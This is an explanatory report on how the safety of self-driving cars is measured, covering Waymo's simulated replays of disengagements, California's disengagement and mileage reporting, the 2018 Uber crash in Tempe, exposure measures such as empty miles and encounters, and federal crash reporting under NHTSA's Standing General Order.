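*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests of parts of the simulator, which check, for instance, that a simulated car brakes as hard as a real one. These tests support the replay's model of the Waymo. Its model of other road users is based on data from human collisions and near-collisions, and it is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check it.

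Replay is better suited to finding faults, because a single event can reveal one. Waymo adds each disengagement to a library of scenarios that engineers can use to test later software, and a replay that exaggerates a danger does little harm in that testing.

### Why supervised miles do not give a driverless crash rate

There are reasons besides the simulator's limits not to treat the 7.5 contacts per million miles as the rate the cars would have had on their own, and Schwall and colleagues don't claim that it is.

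Test drivers cause some crashes as well as preventing others. One of Uber's drivers took control and steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had crossed into the car's lane, then hit a parked car. The software might have done better or worse. The crash reflects how the software and driver performed together, as does every uneventful mile in which the driver was ready to act.

Researchers need a rule for counting crashes that happen just after a supervisor takes over. The federal Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, covers any crash in which the automation was engaged within the previous 30 seconds. Teoh and colleagues count a crash as automated if the supervisor took over only to attempt a last-moment escape. Their rule keeps such crashes on a company's record, but it doesn't count the crashes that supervisors prevented.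 The study calculates crash rates only for driverless operation, the only kind for which Waymo publishes its mileage.

Supervised miles also differ from driverless ones in where and when they are driven. Developers use supervisors where the software is least proven, such as in a new city or a new vehicle. This tends to raise the supervised crash rate, while the supervisors' interventions lower it, and nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

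A supervised fleet also isn't representative of ordinary human drivers. Waymo picks its test drivers for their good records, trains them in defensive driving, restricts their phone use and monitors them for drowsiness. They don't have to steer or plan a route, so they can give all their attention to watching for hazards. Schwall and colleagues expect them to be better at avoiding collisions than someone driving a normal car.

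The driverless miles available in 2020 were too few to support firm conclusions. One collision in 65,000 miles is a rate of 15 per million, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 86. The estimate of 15 is probably too high, because Waymo chose the end date to include the collision.

### California's disengagement reports

Beginning in 2014, California required every company testing self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements once a year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, required a company to count a deactivation only if the technology had failed or safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. A company did not have to count a driver taking over to park for lunch. Schwall and colleagues count any switch out of automated mode, so Waymo's 27,000 or more disengagements in Phoenix are not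 comparable with the California counts.

For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road, whether anyone was at the wheel, who or what ended automated driving, and the cause in plain language. It also listed the miles each car drove in automated mode each month. The regulation did not require an estimate of what would have happened without the takeover.

Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, the latest reporting period, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 4,498,066 for the year to November 2024, about half the previous year's total. Among the larger fleets, Waymo reported 3,346,708 test miles in 2025, Amazon's Zoox 1,213,646 and the robotaxi developer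 Nuro 157,561, according to Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group.

These totals leave out most driverless miles, because companies don't have to report disengagements under the permits that cover commercial service. In the year to November 2024, all companies reported a total of 552,895 driverless test miles. Waymo alone drove about 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, so nearly all of Waymo's miles fell outside the reports.

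California dropped its disengagement reporting requirement in new regulations approved on April 28, 2026, which the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than the regulation's wording. If the department read the definition that broadly, the companies filing reports probably didn't all read it the same way.

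The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* instead requires companies to file monthly reports of each time a test driver takes over because of a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. This requirement begins 120 days after the regulations take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on approval. Companies must also report monthly mileage, hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, and driverless cars that get stuck in traffic.

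Companies have to report the failures "irrespective of the results of simulations". Under the old wording, a company could replay a takeover in simulation, find that nothing would have happened, and conclude that the takeover had not been needed for safe operation. Two companies with identical cars could then report quite different numbers, depending on how much each trusted its simulator.

### Miles per disengagement

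Test miles per disengagement, which journalists and campaigners have often used to rank companies, can be a badly misleading measure. In an invented example, two companies run the same software, which needs help in one of every 10,000 difficult situations. The first tests in a quiet suburb, where its cars meet one difficult situation per mile, and reports 10,000 miles per disengagement. The second tests downtown, where its cars meet ten per mile, and reports 1,000. If the second company also tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, they might step in twice as often. Its figure would then drop to 500, one-twentieth of the first company's, even though the software is the same.

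Companies differ in when they expect safety drivers to take over. In an emergency, Uber expected its drivers to step in only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misidentified something. Waymo's drivers made many cautious takeovers, almost none of which ended in a collision when Waymo replayed them. A company worried about its ranking has an incentive to make its drivers wait longer, which undermines the purpose of having a safety driver.

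The California DMV states that disengagement reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The Robot Report, a trade publication, wrote that most developers, including Waymo and Cruise, have called the reports misleading, but it judged them the best information available in the absence of a standard test. Claims Journal (2020) similarly described them as the only standardised measure of the technology.

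A company's disengagement figures can still be informative when compared with its own earlier figures. Its routes, instructions to drivers and reading of the rules usually change more slowly than its software, so they distort this comparison much less than a comparison with rivals. Nuro reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025. Its miles per disengagement fell from about 2,040 to 650. At the 2024 rate, it would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025, so the increase is too large to plausibly be chance.

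Something changed at Nuro, but the count alone doesn't show what. Consumer Watchdog took the rise as a bad sign for the robotaxi that Nuro planned to launch in San Francisco with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Preparing for that launch might equally have meant new vehicles, busier streets or more cautious drivers, any of which could raise the count even if the software stayed the same or improved. The causes written in the reports might help an outsider decide between these explanations. A sudden rise gives a regulator good reason to question the company.

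The company itself can learn much more from a trend, because it knows when its policies changed and can replay each event. Waymo tracks the rate of minor real and simulated contacts to follow its long-term progress. Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate or large changes in that rate, but not in the rate of severe crashes.

A falling disengagement count may mean that the software needs less help, or that the driver has stopped noticing when it needs help.

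### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo SUV, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The software had been driving for 19 minutes without a takeover, so the drive would have looked good if judged only by disengagements.

The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera.

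| Seconds before impact | The software | The test driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will cross | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Treats her as an unknown, stationary object and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
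| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent, and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was moving across the road. Uber chose the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies. If the car could not avoid a collision within Uber's braking limits, the design did not allow it to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

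The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of the pedestrian for at least 5.6 seconds, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers as one of the contributing factors.

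The Uber test driver appeared qualified, having completed the company's three-week training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had made this more likely by cutting the crew from two people to one. It had cameras in the cars, but rarely checked the footage to see whether drivers were watching the road.

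The crash shows that a test mile is only as well supervised as the driver is attentive, and the mileage total doesn't measure attention. It was one crash, at a company with what the NTSB called an inadequate safety culture, so it doesn't show that supervision fails everywhere. Complacency should get worse as the software improves, because the driver has less to do. Stricter monitoring, of the kind Waymo describes, should help.

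Uber's cars had also driven that 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, without exposing the flaw. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, they had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of those another vehicle hit the test car, so the record would have suggested that the main risk was being hit by other drivers.

The case also shows a problem with California's new failure reports. The car reported no sensor or system failure that night because every component worked as Uber had designed it to. If an alert driver had taken over two seconds earlier, a company might have decided in good faith that there was no malfunction to report. The new definition includes "degraded" performance, which could cover such a case, but the company still has to judge whether it does.

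### The risk that testing puts on other people

Unlike a robotaxi passenger, the pedestrian in Tempe had no say in whether she was exposed to Uber's test car, which posed risks that an ordinary Volvo would not have. Uber's system switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever it was driving, partly because the two companies' radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done less well, but the NTSB concluded that turning it off without fully replacing it had made testing more dangerous.

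Supervised testing covers too few miles for deaths alone to show whether it is more dangerous than ordinary driving. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, California's 9 million test miles a year would produce about one death every ten years. Waymo's 6.1 million supervised miles in 2019 included no serious injuries, but at the rate later measured for human drivers on Waymo's streets, people would have had only about 1.3 serious-injury crashes over that distance. With an average that low, they would have had more than a one-in-four chance of having none.

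Regulators have to manage the risk of supervised testing without measuring it precisely. After its fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, Uber put a second person back in each car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. It also kept Volvo's braking system active and allowed its own software to brake hard to reduce the force of a collision. The NTSB urged Arizona to require developers to apply for permission to test and submit a plan for handling inattentive drivers. It also asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary.

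California's 2026 rules require a developer of ordinary-sized cars to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before it may test without one, and to submit a safety case. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate was below 60 per million miles, a limit more than 30 times the national rate of reported crashes. That limit would apply to the car with a safety driver, who is absent in the next phase of testing.

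## Measuring exposure: which miles count

A crash rate that combines supervised and driverless miles does not give the rate for either kind of driving. A mileage total can also combine empty and occupied cars, freeways and side streets, and day and night driving. In most of these cases, a mile belongs in the total if a crash during that mile would have been counted. Leaving out such a mile makes the rate too high, and including a mile whose crashes are not counted makes it too low.

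A crash count that isn't divided by miles driven mostly reflects the size of the fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counts 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025, and 186 more by early October 2026. Waymo drove about 5 million driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2024, which gives a rate of about 14 crashes per million miles. The 405 crashes since then occurred over at least 62 million miles, a rate of at most 6.5 per million. Both rates are rough, because the counts may include crashes with a test driver aboard and because federal reporting rules became less strict in June 2025. Still, driving increased much more than crashes did.

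### Who or what was driving

Teoh and colleagues judged that 89 of Waymo's crashes from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 were, or may have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. Of these, 64 happened during about 50 million miles of driverless operation, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Dividing all 89 by the same mileage would give 1.78, which is 39 percent too high, because that mileage excludes the miles on which the other 25 crashes happened. Dividing driverless crashes by a total of "autonomous" miles that includes supervised driving would make the rate too low.

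The federal crash form has a field for the type of operator. Waymo enters "None" for a car with no driver, while Cruise always entered a remote operator. A researcher who counts driverless crashes by selecting only "None" therefore misses Cruise's. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that this method gives 456 driverless crashes for 2021 to 2024, of which 455 are Waymo's.

People sometimes drive self-driving cars themselves. Teoh and colleagues removed 107 of 977 reported incidents because a person was driving. Some of these are in the data because of the federal order's 30-second rule. Including such crashes but dividing by automated miles alone makes the crash rate slightly too high.

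A more serious error biases the comparison in the other direction. If people switch the system on for easy stretches and drive the hard ones themselves, its miles are easier than average, and comparing them with all human driving makes the system look safer than it is. This matters most for driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, because a driverless car has no driver aboard to take over on hard stretches.

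### Roads, parking, hours and weather

Freeways have no crossings, cyclists or pedestrians, and they usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Including freeway miles when comparing a fleet with human driving on surface streets therefore makes the fleet look safer than it is. Waymo uses a surface-street benchmark, and its estimate that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes matches a calculation using all 271.3 million miles in its published total. Either that total already excludes freeway miles or the comparison includes some. Any effect is small. If 10 million of those miles were on freeways and had no injury crashes, removing them would lower Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from about 82 percent to about 81 percent.

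The mix of roads can also change suddenly. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas but paused all of it after California's ban (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A fleet that stops driving on freeways will probably have more crashes per mile afterwards, even if it drives every street as well as before.

A parked car adds no miles, but other drivers can still hit it. Police data count a legally parked car as a fixed object, not as a vehicle in the crash. Waymo therefore leaves out collisions in which its car was in park, either in a marked space or within 18 inches of the curb. Including them would make its rate too high compared with the human one. Police do count cars stopped in traffic, so leaving those out would make Waymo's rate too low, and by a much larger margin. In 28 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes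 in the Teoh study, the Waymo was stationary.

Crash rates are generally higher late at night than during the day. Of the same 64 crashes, 41 percent happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may be worse at driving at night, or they may do more of their driving then, as one would expect of a taxi service. Distinguishing between these explanations requires mileage by time of day, but the human mileage that Waymo uses is an annual average. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, the all-day human crash rate is too low a benchmark and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

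A fleet that drives only during easier hours has the opposite bias. Until the autumn of 2026, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stopped at 10 p.m., and the company then extended service by only an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times. Avoiding bad weather has the same effect, because a company that takes its cars off the road in a storm has no storm miles, while the human crash rate includes people who drove through it. Only two of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads, too few to show much about rain.

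### Empty miles

A robotaxi drives empty while it waits for a request and on the way to a pickup. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, makes companies report these two kinds of miles separately from miles with a passenger aboard. In *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim found that about 54 percent of 86.3 million Waymo miles in California from August 2023 to December 2025 had a passenger. The share was 36 percent in the first month and levelled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025. Hubbard reports that the share of Waymo's miles in the state without a rider then rose from 41.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9 percent in the third, when the company drove 33.3 million miles there.

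Miles driven with no one in the car belong in the denominator, because an empty car can still hit a pedestrian or another vehicle. They complicate comparisons of injuries, though, because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt. The same collision will therefore injure fewer people on average if the car is an empty robotaxi.

The IIHS data show how large this effect might be. Of Waymo's 64 possibly police-reportable driverless crashes, 31 involved an empty car and 33 involved a car with someone aboard. Somebody was hurt, or may have been, in 6 of the crashes with an empty car and 15 of those with an occupied one. The rest caused only property damage.

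If the empty cars' crashes had led to injuries as often as the others, about 14 of them would have done so instead of 6, and the total would have risen from 21 to 29. Waymo's rate would have risen from 0.42 to 0.58 per million miles. Human drivers had a rate of 1.71 on the same basis, so the reduction would have shrunk from 75 percent to 66 percent. Most of Waymo's advantage would remain, but a noticeable part of it comes from driving with empty seats.

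This estimate assumes that the two groups of crashes were otherwise alike, but they may not have been. Jang points out that an occupied car is on a paid trip, which may differ in route, time and speed from a repositioning trip. The same pattern appears in Jang's own sample, which covers other companies as well as Waymo and uses a stricter threshold. In that sample, 14 percent of crashes with an empty car caused an injury, compared with 44 percent of those with an occupied one. Occupancy accounted for about 42 percent of the difference between driverless and human crashes in the share that caused an injury.

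Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in a crash, inside or outside its car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Through June 2026, crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82 percent less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers, the same reduction as for injury crashes. If empty seats explained most of the reduction in injuries, the reduction in airbag deployments should be clearly smaller.

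That is a good argument against empty cars explaining the whole result, but a weaker one against their having a modest effect. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police, but it makes no such adjustment for airbags. Without the injury adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. Injury crashes also include many minor ones in which no airbag fires, so the two reductions could differ for reasons unrelated to who was in the car. Those differences could easily hide an effect of eight or nine percentage points, like the one estimated above.

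### Trips, hours and passenger miles

Having fewer people in cars is a benefit if the number of cars stays the same, but Teoh and colleagues note that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse it. The size of the effect depends on what the ride replaces. At the third-quarter share of empty miles, Waymo drives about 1.9 miles for each mile with a passenger. If its injury crash rate per mile is 18 percent of the human rate, its rate per mile with a passenger is about 35 percent. For someone who would otherwise have driven directly there, the reduction is therefore about 65 percent rather than 82 percent. If the ride replaces an Uber or Lyft, most of this correction disappears, because those drivers are estimated to drive more than 40 percent of their miles without a passenger.

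The denominator also affects how quickly a fleet appears to improve. Hubbard reports that Waymo's collisions in California, counting any contact, fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third. Over that time, miles rose 18 percent and rides fell 3 percent. The second-quarter rates below are calculated from those percentages.

| Waymo in California, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
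|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 291 | 201 | −31% |
| Per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 | −41% |
| Per million miles with a passenger | 17.5 | 11.6 | −34% |
| Per 100,000 rides | 6.9 | 4.9 | −29% |

All four measures improved, so the extra empty driving does not explain the fall, though it does exaggerate it. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50 percent in the quarter, and if many of them were on quiet streets, the rate per mile would have dropped without any change in how the cars drove. The rate per ride, or collisions per trip, is closer to what a passenger or a city might want to know.

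Measuring exposure in hours instead of miles can change the ranking of two fleets. In an invented example, one fleet works downtown at an average of 12 mph and has 3 crashes per million miles, while another works in the suburbs at 30 mph and has 2. The suburban fleet looks safer by the mile, but it has 60 crashes per million hours and the downtown fleet has 36. Hours make sense for comparing the risk of time spent in traffic, but most people travel to get somewhere, and driving more slowly doesn't shorten the distance. Hours also increase while a car waits at the curb, even though it covers no miles. In California, CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* requires companies in the pilot programme to report how long each car waits between trips. For Waymo's paid service, Abdelhalim puts the average wait at about 18 minutes by the end of 2025.

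Passenger miles multiply distance by the number of people carried. Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis* counts 15 passenger miles when three people share a five-mile ride, and none when a car is empty. Passenger miles suit comparisons with buses or trains, where the question is the risk to each traveller. They are a poor measure of driving because a full car accumulates them faster than a car with one rider but is no less likely to hit a cyclist. Waymo's California trips averaged about 1.4 passengers.

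### Who publishes miles

No US federal rule requires companies to report how far their self-driving cars drive. Teoh and colleagues had crash reports from Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others, but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because it voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and the others publish little or none.

Federal action so far has concerned crashes rather than miles driven. NHTSA's 2026 notice to reinstate data collection under the Standing General Order describes incident reports for certain crashes. According to the law firm Sidley, the US Department of Transportation's spring 2025 agenda included a proposed rule that would largely turn the order into a regulation, which would make crash reporting more durable without necessarily adding mileage data. NHTSA has withdrawn AV STEP, a separate proposal for a safety, transparency and evaluation programme.

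The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, complained in 2026 that the federal crash data are of limited use because they don't account for the number of vehicles or miles. It is right, though companies could fix much of the problem by publishing their own mileage. Teoh and colleagues ask for a standard report of miles by month and place that separates driverless from supervised operation.

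The deployment rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 go further. Every company with a permit for commercial service must report each quarter how many miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode on public roads. The first report covers the first full quarter after the rules took effect, which would be July to September 2026 if they took effect on approval. Companies must also send the department their full federal crash reports. If the department publishes both, outsiders will be able to calculate a crash rate for every commercial fleet in the state. They won't be able to separate freeway miles from street miles, or day from night, because the mileage rule doesn't require companies to report road type or time of day.

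The CPUC collects much more, including data on individual trips, and its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) extended that reporting to pilot services with more than 300 trips a quarter. Companies redact most of this data as confidential. Monthly totals of trips, passengers and the different kinds of miles remain public, which made Abdelhalim's study possible.

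Reporting rules also depend on how regulators classify a vehicle. Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, according to Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026). The company carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with human drivers who use its driver-assistance software, so those miles don't count as autonomous.

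Other countries can give regulators better data without making it public. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to store its positions, the times when it drove itself, and the weather, and to give these data to the Federal Motor Transport Authority on request. The authority could work out mileage by road, hour and weather from these records, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

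### Counting encounters

Miles are a stand-in for the situations that a car meets along the way. Encounter-based exposure counts the situations themselves, such as each time a car approaches a lane closure or crosses a cyclist's path. For any one hazard,

crashes per mile = encounters per mile × crashes per encounter

The first factor depends mostly on where and when the car drives, and the second on how well it drives.

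Suppose a fleet meets one lane closure per 1,000 miles on city streets and one per 100 miles on freeways, and wrongly enters one closure in 2,000. It will make 0.5 of these errors per million miles on city streets and 5 on freeways. If the fleet drives only on city streets and then moves a fifth of its miles to freeways, its overall rate rises from 0.5 to 1.4 per million miles, although the software and the error rate per closure are the same. A regulator needs the rate per closure to judge whether a company has fixed a fault in handling construction zones.

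Crashes with cyclists show why the measure of exposure matters when comparing robotaxis with human drivers. Waymo had three in the IIHS data, a rate 19 percent above the human rate, but with so few crashes the interval runs from 62 percent below the human rate to well over three times as high. A robotaxi that works mainly in dense neighbourhoods probably meets more cyclists per mile than the average driver in the surrounding urban area. If so, its crash rate would compare better with the human rate per cyclist met than per mile. Checking this would require counts of the cyclists both groups meet, which most human-driven cars don't record.

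Encounter counts taken from a fleet's own logs include only the hazards the software recognised. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may log neither the closure nor the error, so the worst failures can be missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the rate. A road agency's list of closures would be a more reliable basis for the denominator. Researchers also have to decide how close a cyclist must come to count as an encounter, and a broad definition lowers the rate by adding many harmless encounters.

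### Estimating exposure from the cars that get hit

Quasi-induced exposure compares groups of drivers whose mileage is unknown. It uses two-vehicle crashes in which one driver was clearly at fault. The other driver was involved only by being on the road, so the method treats the not-at-fault vehicles as a random sample of traffic. A group that makes up 4 percent of those vehicles presumably does about 4 percent of the driving.

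In a hypothetical 1,000 such crashes in one city, robotaxis are involved but not at fault in 40 and at fault in 8, and human drivers account for the rest.

| | At fault | Not at fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 8 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Human drivers | 992 | 960 | 1.03 |

Dividing 0.20 by 1.03 gives 0.19, so the robotaxis cause crashes at about a fifth of the human rate for the same amount of driving. This assumes that, mile for mile, other drivers are as likely to hit a robotaxi as any other car. If robotaxis brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them twice as often, the 40 robotaxis that were not at fault represent only half as much driving as the method assumes, and the true ratio is about 0.39, twice the estimate.

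Waymo's published mileage allows a test of the assumption on real crashes. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that a Waymo was the striking vehicle twice and the struck vehicle 13 times. Treating the striking driver as at fault gives Waymo a ratio of at-fault to not-at-fault crashes of 0.15, against 1 for human drivers. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the car in front 0.09 times as often as human drivers did. The two results differ because other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 0.6 times as often per mile as they hit human-driven ones. Quasi-induced exposure therefore undercounted Waymo's driving and made Waymo look somewhat worse than it was, although 13 crashes are too few to rule out that its cars are struck as often as human-driven ones.

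The method is useful mainly because it can cover companies that publish no mileage. Jang used it that way for rear-end crashes and got a ratio of 0.12 across all operators. But it needs a reliable record of who hit whom, which company accounts may not provide. When Jang had a language model read the companies' crash descriptions, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 cases where the recorded damage indicated that it was, so Jang based the main estimate on the damage fields. The method also cannot be used when a car hits a tree, because there is no innocent driver to count.

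## Counting crashes: what gets reported and what does not

Jang analysed crash accounts that companies wrote to comply with the federal Standing General Order. Reports filed under the order are the most comprehensive public source on self-driving crashes in the United States. NHTSA created the order to get early warning of defects, not to measure how safe the cars are, and it warns against using the raw counts to compare companies. Researchers still calculate crash rates from the counts because no other source covers every operator.

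### How a crash becomes a record

The order binds only the companies it names, of which there were 106 in spring 2026, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company's car counts as involved if it touched something or if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed to someone else's collision.

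Under the order's 30-second rule, a company cannot leave out a crash because a person took control at the last moment, as Uber's test driver did in Tempe. The duty to report begins when the company has "notice", which means information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not checked it.

A company must report a crash within five days if somebody died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It doesn't matter whose car the injured person was in. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report.

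Until June 16, 2025, the monthly reports covered any contact, however light. Teoh and colleagues found records of cars that had run over small debris or been hit by the arm of a parking gate. Since then, under the third amendment, a company has to file a monthly report only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, its car struck another vehicle or object, or no other vehicle was involved. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to filter out many of the cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary self-driving car, because reports of minor "fender benders" seldom gave it anything to act on.

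The narrower definition of a reportable crash, introduced in the summer of 2025, probably excludes many crashes that were previously reported. Teoh and colleagues examined 736 crashes from before the change, and in 368 of them the self-driving car was stationary and the crash was too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. A fleet's count could therefore have dropped sharply after the change even if its cars drove exactly as before, and a graph that spans the change combines counts made under two definitions.

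Waymo's main comparisons use injuries and airbag deployments, which the change affects much less. Waymo states that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the amended order does not require reports of some of these crashes. If a driver taps a stationary robotaxi from behind, complains of a sore neck and goes home, and the damage is under $1,000, neither the five-day rule nor the monthly rule applies. Such cases are probably rare, and Waymo may report them anyway, but rear-end crashes are the most common type among Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

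NHTSA has changed little since. In September 2025 it restored the crash's zip code, which it had dropped from the form that June. In May 2026, after reading fourteen public comments, it decided to keep the order unchanged. The reporting requirement ends in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends the order again or finishes the planned regulation.

California has had its own crash form, OL 316, since 2014. Companies testing Level 4 cars must file it after any crash that causes death, injury or property damage of any amount. The federal threshold was originally similar, but now, if another driver does $400 of damage to a stationary test car, the company must report the crash to California but not to the federal government.

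The new federal threshold is closer to the rules for human drivers, who in California and Texas must report a crash to the police at $1,000 of damage. But the same bump can be reportable for a self-driving car and not for an ordinary one, because self-driving cars carry expensive sensors in exposed places. A knock that leaves a $300 scratch on an old sedan may cost a robotaxi operator thousands.

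### Duplicates, redactions and crashes nobody noticed

Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents. Some of the extra records were updates. Others came from two companies reporting the same crash because the order named both. General Motors repeated the reports of Cruise, which it owned, and Transdev, the contractor that handled Waymo's test drivers, repeated Waymo's.

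The third amendment mostly ended double reporting by companies, but anyone using older data still has to remove the duplicates, which is easy to get wrong. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) removed them by matching report numbers. This finds updates, which keep the original report's number, but misses a second company's report of the same crash, because that report has its own number.

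The same study pooled Level 2 and Level 4 crashes and found that airbags had deployed in most of them. This reflects the reporting rules more than the cars, because a Level 2 crash enters the data only if it is fairly severe, whereas Level 4 companies were reporting every crash, however minor. In Teoh and colleagues' Level 4 sample, 641 of the 736 crashes had no reported injury. Companies have also sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct the records.

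A company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions it was built for), and the narrative of what happened. Outsiders need these fields most. Without the second, they can't tell whether a car crashed because it had left those conditions. Nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read were at least partly redacted, and some were blank.

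Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to treat details of crashes on public roads as confidential. That seems right for the crash narrative. A company may have a fair claim to protect how its software works, but under NHTSA's order it already has to bracket only the specific words it wants to protect.

Some crashes never reach the data because the company doesn't know about them. Consumer Reports cites two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of one two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports wants carmakers to be required to look for crashes wherever they have the technical means. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, saying it already covers information from any source. That doesn't fully answer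 the complaint about carmakers that receive no information because they haven't set up a way to collect it.

This gap matters much less for a robotaxi fleet, whose operator monitors its cars constantly. But it can make a carmaker with good data links appear to have more crashes than one without them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public guide to the data, warns of this.

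The number of reports is also growing. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports of automated-driving crashes a year, 2,810 of them on the five-day track. Teoh and colleagues read each narrative in three and a half years of data to judge how severe the crash was, but doing so will soon be impractical.

### Which crashes to compare

Researchers can count every contact, which gives them plenty of events but few that they can match with human drivers' crash records. If they count only crashes above some level of harm, the match is cleaner but there are very few events.

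A count of every contact is the least useful measure for comparing self-driving cars with human drivers, because people seldom report a tapped bumper. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. When a car rolls at 2 mph into a stopped car of the same weight and the two move on together, each changes speed by 1 mph, so these collisions are mostly parking-speed nudges and light scrapes. The share ranges from 34 percent in Austin to 43 percent in San Francisco. These figures exclude collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, for whom a small change in a car's speed is a poor guide to injury.

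The 41 percent is a good reason to distrust headlines about the number of Waymo crashes. But we can't conclude from it that Waymo's crashes are milder than human drivers' crashes, because there is no reliable human figure to compare it with.

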